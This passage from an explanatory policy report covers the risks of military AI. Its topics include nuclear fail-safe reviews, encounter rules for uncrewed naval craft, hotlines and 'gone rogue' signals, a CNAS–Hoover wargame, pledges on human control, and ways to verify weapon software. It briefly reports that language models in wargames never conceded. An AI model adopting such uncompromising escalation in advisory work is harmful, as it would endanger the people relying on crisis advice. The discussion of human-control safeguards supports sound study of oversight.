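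Torges expects militaries to adopt the first two safeguards willingly, because they protect the commander's control. Commanders often resist two-party approval because it restricts them, and it usually can't be adopted without their agreement. For example, officers in an American nuclear missile crew must act together to launch, but nobody has to approve the president's order. A second approval would also take too long for a ship defending itself against a missile, though it is practical for a strike on an enemy base.

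Nuclear fail-safe reviews look for weaknesses across a whole system. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, describes them in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* as independent, periodic reviews of how well a country protects its nuclear weapons against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out such reviews and to cover AI in them. It warns that checking that a human is in the loop is not enough, because AI can also shape the information that leaders receive.

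The United States uses AI widely around its nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that the commander of US nuclear forces said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse large streams of data.

A thorough review might have caught some of the problems behind the alarms of 1979 and 1980. Reviewers could have asked how test data might reach the live warning computers, or found the Pacific Command procedure that launched an aircraft whenever officers called a conference. AI makes such reviews harder. Earlier reviews assumed that systems mostly behave as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately, and NTI warns that these assumptions may no longer hold. A review can also examine only one country's systems, so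 it cannot find dangerous interactions with a rival's.

### Rules for encounters between rivals

American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other throughout the 1960s, and some of them collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their manoeuvres and refrain from mock attacks, such as pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to discuss incidents.

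According to CNAS, the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them. In 1988, for example, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. The agreement may not account for all of the improvement, since relations between the superpowers were getting better when they signed it. Still, it is the best historical evidence that adversaries can reduce dangerous encounters without much trust.

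Agreements between China and India limit military build-ups along their disputed border, but they did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020. CNAS suggests that the agreements may still have saved lives, because the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms. Cooperation has deteriorated since then, and CNAS warns that breaking one rule can undermine the others. In a crisis, a state may treat a violation as a justification for escalating.

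#### Gaps for uncrewed craft

The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which navies around the Western Pacific adopted in 2014, sets out common signals and safety procedures. China and the United States also have a 2014 memorandum on air and sea encounters, with a 2015 supplement on aircraft. In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), Shugart, a retired American submarine officer who also wrote the CNAS report, points out that these documents are poorly suited to uncrewed craft.

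The code and the memorandum both appear to exclude uncrewed vessels from their definitions of a warship. The memorandum discourages commanders from shining lasers at people, but has no rule against blinding a drone boat's sensors or jamming its control link. Either act could trigger an automated reply, as the jamming did in the invented case of the patrol boats. An uncrewed craft may also be unable to communicate on the usual radio frequencies, so a captain who follows the rules and calls it may get no answer and could mistake the silence for hostility, as the crew of the Vincennes did with an airliner.

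Better rules would not prevent every incident. Shugart argues that the Russian pilots who dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea in 2023 would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. But the CNAS report concludes that an agreement probably would not have prevented the collision with the drone, because a state that wants to harass its rival can break the rules.

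#### Hotlines and distress signals

Hotlines let officers explain an accident or ask the other side to stop. CNAS considers the Cold War military links between Washington and Moscow useful for defusing crises. China and the United States have used theirs much less. CNAS thinks Beijing treats contact between the two militaries as a reward for better American behaviour, while Washington sees it as most useful when relations are worst.

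A hotline is too slow for an exchange with a reply every two seconds, even if both sides answer it. It is much more useful if the weapons also have a delay or cap on their replies, because the officers on the line then still have something to negotiate.

A distress signal for machines would be faster. Shugart proposes a signal announcing that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. In the invented case, A's boat could have broadcast it while swerving, and B's software could have moved away instead of firing. But an attacker could send the same signal as a trick. Rivals could reduce that risk by agreeing that a craft which sends the signal must also stop its engines, or that the other side may disable it if it keeps approaching.

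CNAS also proposes that China and the United States set common radio frequencies for uncrewed craft, avoid interfering with their navigation and control systems, and not arm the craft with nuclear weapons. Shugart adds that the two militaries could define types of area where uncrewed craft would carry no weapons, and announce specific zones during a crisis. But under CNAS's plan, either side could at any time suspend all the rules except those on nuclear weapons, which would make the agreement easier to sign but less dependable in a crisis.

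### The CNAS and Hoover exercise

CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution explored these ideas in an exercise with officials, military officers and AI experts. In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire exercises around the disputed Spratly Islands. The United States sent an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines, and both powers had large numbers of uncrewed craft nearby. Jacquelyn Schneider divided the participants into groups with different encounter rules in place before the crisis, and asked them how it might develop.

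The results gave limited support to encounter rules. Shugart concluded that the rules might not work in a full-blown crisis, because both sides could want to use uncrewed craft for attacks that kill nobody. He described such attacks as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a way to apply pressure without starting a war. He expected the rules to be more useful in ordinary times, when they could prevent an accident that starts a crisis. This kind of exercise collects expert opinions about one scenario, so it can't show how many accidents a rule would prevent.

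The participants still thought that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused to. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports Shugart's reasons. The United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft this way anyway. A public declaration would put pressure on China and let the United States shape later negotiations. Predictable American craft would also make accidents less likely, even if Chinese craft behaved recklessly.

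The first reason also weakens the case for adopting the rules. If American craft would follow them anyway, adopting them changes only what other countries know. That knowledge can be valuable, since a Chinese officer who knows that American boats always turn away from a collision has less reason to fear one that comes close. But the officer could exploit that knowledge by using a few fishing boats to push the American boats out of an area.

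Shugart acknowledges that China may not reciprocate, and that a declaration could make Beijing more suspicious because Washington would be setting the terms. The objection is strongest for rules that limit a state's ability to defend itself. The United States would give up little by adopting rules about lights, radio signals and safe distances on its own, and it would keep the right to suspend them.

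### AI that supports restraint

Automation could also help people slow or end a crisis, but most of the suggested uses are still proposals:

| Use | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier or clearer warning | Militaries are developing it, with few public results | It may produce more alerts than officers can check |
| Checking for false alarms | A simple program failed at this in 1980, and newer methods are mostly proposals | It may dismiss a real attack |
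| Noticing a rival's conciliatory moves | Proposed | A withdrawal can look like regrouping |
| Drafting ways out of a crisis | Proposed, though instructions have calmed language models in games | Leaders may not want a compromise |
| Monitoring a ceasefire | Monitors have used drones and cameras, mostly with human analysts | It records violations but cannot stop them |

Warning software helps most when a state plans to launch on warning and its leaders have only minutes to decide. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders could have days or weeks in other situations. Faster processing matters much less in those cases.

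More warnings do not always help. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, asks what Stanislav Petrov, who correctly doubted a warning in 1983, would have done with dozens of simultaneous high-confidence alerts. Software that combined related alerts and showed which sensor each came from would reduce this problem.

A program that checks for false alarms is safest if it can flag a warning as doubtful but cannot cancel it. Suppose the program recognises 90 percent of false alarms but wrongly dismisses 2 percent of real attacks. NORAD was evaluating about 98 possible threats a year around 1980, and if all were false, the program would identify about 88 of them. But if it removed those warnings without telling officers, it could also hide a real attack. Showing officers each warning along with any reasons to doubt it would let them check those reasons against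 data from the other sensors.

Officers might also ignore good advice. In a tabletop exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), participants discounted information from AI tools and trusted human sources more. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted its system, perhaps because the crew had trained with it, while the exercise participants were using unfamiliar tools. Distrust of AI tools would protect officers from a false warning, but could also make them reject a tool's correct judgement that an alarm was false.

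Other exercises have involved more people but have not settled the question. CSIS's *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways* describes eight sessions on crisis decisions with nearly 150 participants in total. CSIS designed the sessions to inform discussion, not to produce replicable results.

People in a fight often miss conciliatory moves because they are watching for the next attack, and software that detects these moves could help. If 12 of a rival's 40 boats turned back and switched off their radars, a program could alert officers who were busy with the other 28. It would have to report the movement without giving a reason for it, because the boats might be retreating, refuelling or preparing to attack from another direction.

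AI could also draft proposals for ending a crisis, such as a matching withdrawal or a carefully worded apology in both languages. After the EP-3 collision, a language model could have produced 20 versions of the American letter in a few minutes, but wording caused only part of the 11-day delay. Both governments also had to decide what they could accept. The language models in Payne's games never conceded anything, and an adviser that behaved like them would be a poor choice for this work without different instructions or training.

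Ceasefire monitoring is the measure with the most practical experience. From 2014 to 2022, international monitors in eastern Ukraine used drones and cameras alongside patrols and recorded hundreds of thousands of violations. AI could search such images faster and might help a government recognize that a shot was an isolated incident. But the fighting continued despite the monitoring, because knowing who broke a ceasefire does not force anyone to observe it.

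### Human-control pledges and law

American policy on autonomous weapons still rests on the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. Breaking Defense reported at the time that it added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the approval process, but no major new limits on developing such weapons. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update, which Small Wars Journal (2026) called the "pivotal near-term deliverable" on autonomy. It was due in early September, but there was no sign of a public replacement by early December. The order also requires an annual review, according to CSIS.

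The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", remains vague. According to Just Security, American diplomats defended the wording in 2016 by arguing that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. That flexibility is reasonable for a policy that covers both a ship's gun and a long-range drone, but a rival can learn little from it about what any particular weapon will do.

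A Senate committee has proposed more specific rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its draft of the annual defence bill, which would require autonomous weapons to have:

- a way for human operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe mechanism that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic they used to select targets

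The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses, which would give the military more to learn from than the few accidents that become public. It would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to select nuclear targets. The committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check these weapons against "adaptive adversaries", but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee finished the draft in June. To become law, the draft would still need approval from both houses of Congress and the president's signature.

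None of these American rules controls how a rival's weapons respond. The November 2024 statement by China and the United States on human control of nuclear weapons is one of the few pledges on military AI that major rivals share. Breaking Defense (2025) notes that Britain and France have issued similar statements, and proposes extending the agreement to other nuclear powers and working out how to implement and verify it. The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not warning software or conventional forces such as patrol boats.

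Follow-up has been slow. China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when the two countries' presidents met in October 2025, but in early May 2026 CNAS (2026) reported that no further discussions had taken place. It suggested moving talks on AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports that the presidents met in Beijing later in May and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The agreement is useful but does not limit any weapons.

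Wider efforts have won support from many countries but few of the strongest military powers. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. In November 2025, 156 states supported a similar text in the Assembly's disarmament committee, but the United States joined Russia in opposing it.

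Government experts have also discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for about a decade, in talks that require consensus. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that the group's draft text was ready to serve as the basis for negotiations, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but Just Security found in July that the talks had not met their main goals, partly because states still disagreed about definitions. Russia has been openly reluctant. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who said in 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

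An international summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 had a similar result. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, neither the United States nor China joined the summit's declaration, although the Chinese delegation promoted its own idea of "human-centered" military AI. CIGI reports that Israel and Russia did not sign either.

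A treaty that required human control might not prevent a runaway exchange. Two navies could comply by having officers approve each weapon's deployment in advance, and the weapons could still trigger each other hours later. Rules on the strength and number of automatic replies would address that problem more directly, but compliance would be even harder to check.

### Verifying software

Because software can change without any visible sign, an agreement that limits autonomy asks each side to trust something it cannot see. CNAS divides the features of uncrewed craft by how easily a rival can check them:

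| A rival can often check | A rival usually cannot check |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and distance from other craft | Whether a person or software is in control |
| Lights, markings and broadcast signals | The conditions under which the craft will fire |
| Visible weapons | Whether a weapon is nuclear |
| Behaviour in routine encounters | How the owner will respond if it loses the craft |

CNAS recommends basing agreements on features that rivals can check. A rule that keeps armed drones ten kilometres from a disputed island would be much easier to verify than a ban on autonomous fire near it, which would be almost impossible to check. The distance would also give people time to react. Limiting a boat to three missiles prevents it from launching a fourth, whereas nobody outside a navy can confirm that its software stops after firing back three times. Physical limits like this are less flexible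 than software, so a rival can trust them more.

Provoking a craft and watching how it reacts can also reveal something about its rules. CNAS expects militaries to do this to gather intelligence. The craft may respond by firing a missile, however, and its operator can change the software the next day. Founders Pledge notes that a craft must have some autonomy if it keeps working normally after losing its radio link, but an opponent would usually learn this only after a conflict had begun and both sides were jamming each other.

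Governments could also publish more about their controls. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through its approval process. If the Pentagon named them, a rival would know which weapons had faced extra scrutiny, though it would still have no proof of how they behave.

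Inspections are a more demanding option, and the United States and China disagree about them. American officials usually see verification as a way to build trust. CNAS reports that China tends to want trust first, fears that inspections favour the stronger side, and prefers arrangements with many countries to bilateral ones.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution that would not require a state to reveal its software in advance. Each weapon would keep a sealed record of its operation and of the human decisions behind an attack. Its owner would deposit a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. After a suspicious incident, inspectors could ask to see the record and check it against the fingerprint. This could help two governments settle a dispute over who fired first, but only after the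 shooting had stopped. The method can expose later tampering but not a record that was false from the start, and an owner might refuse to open a record that contained military secrets.
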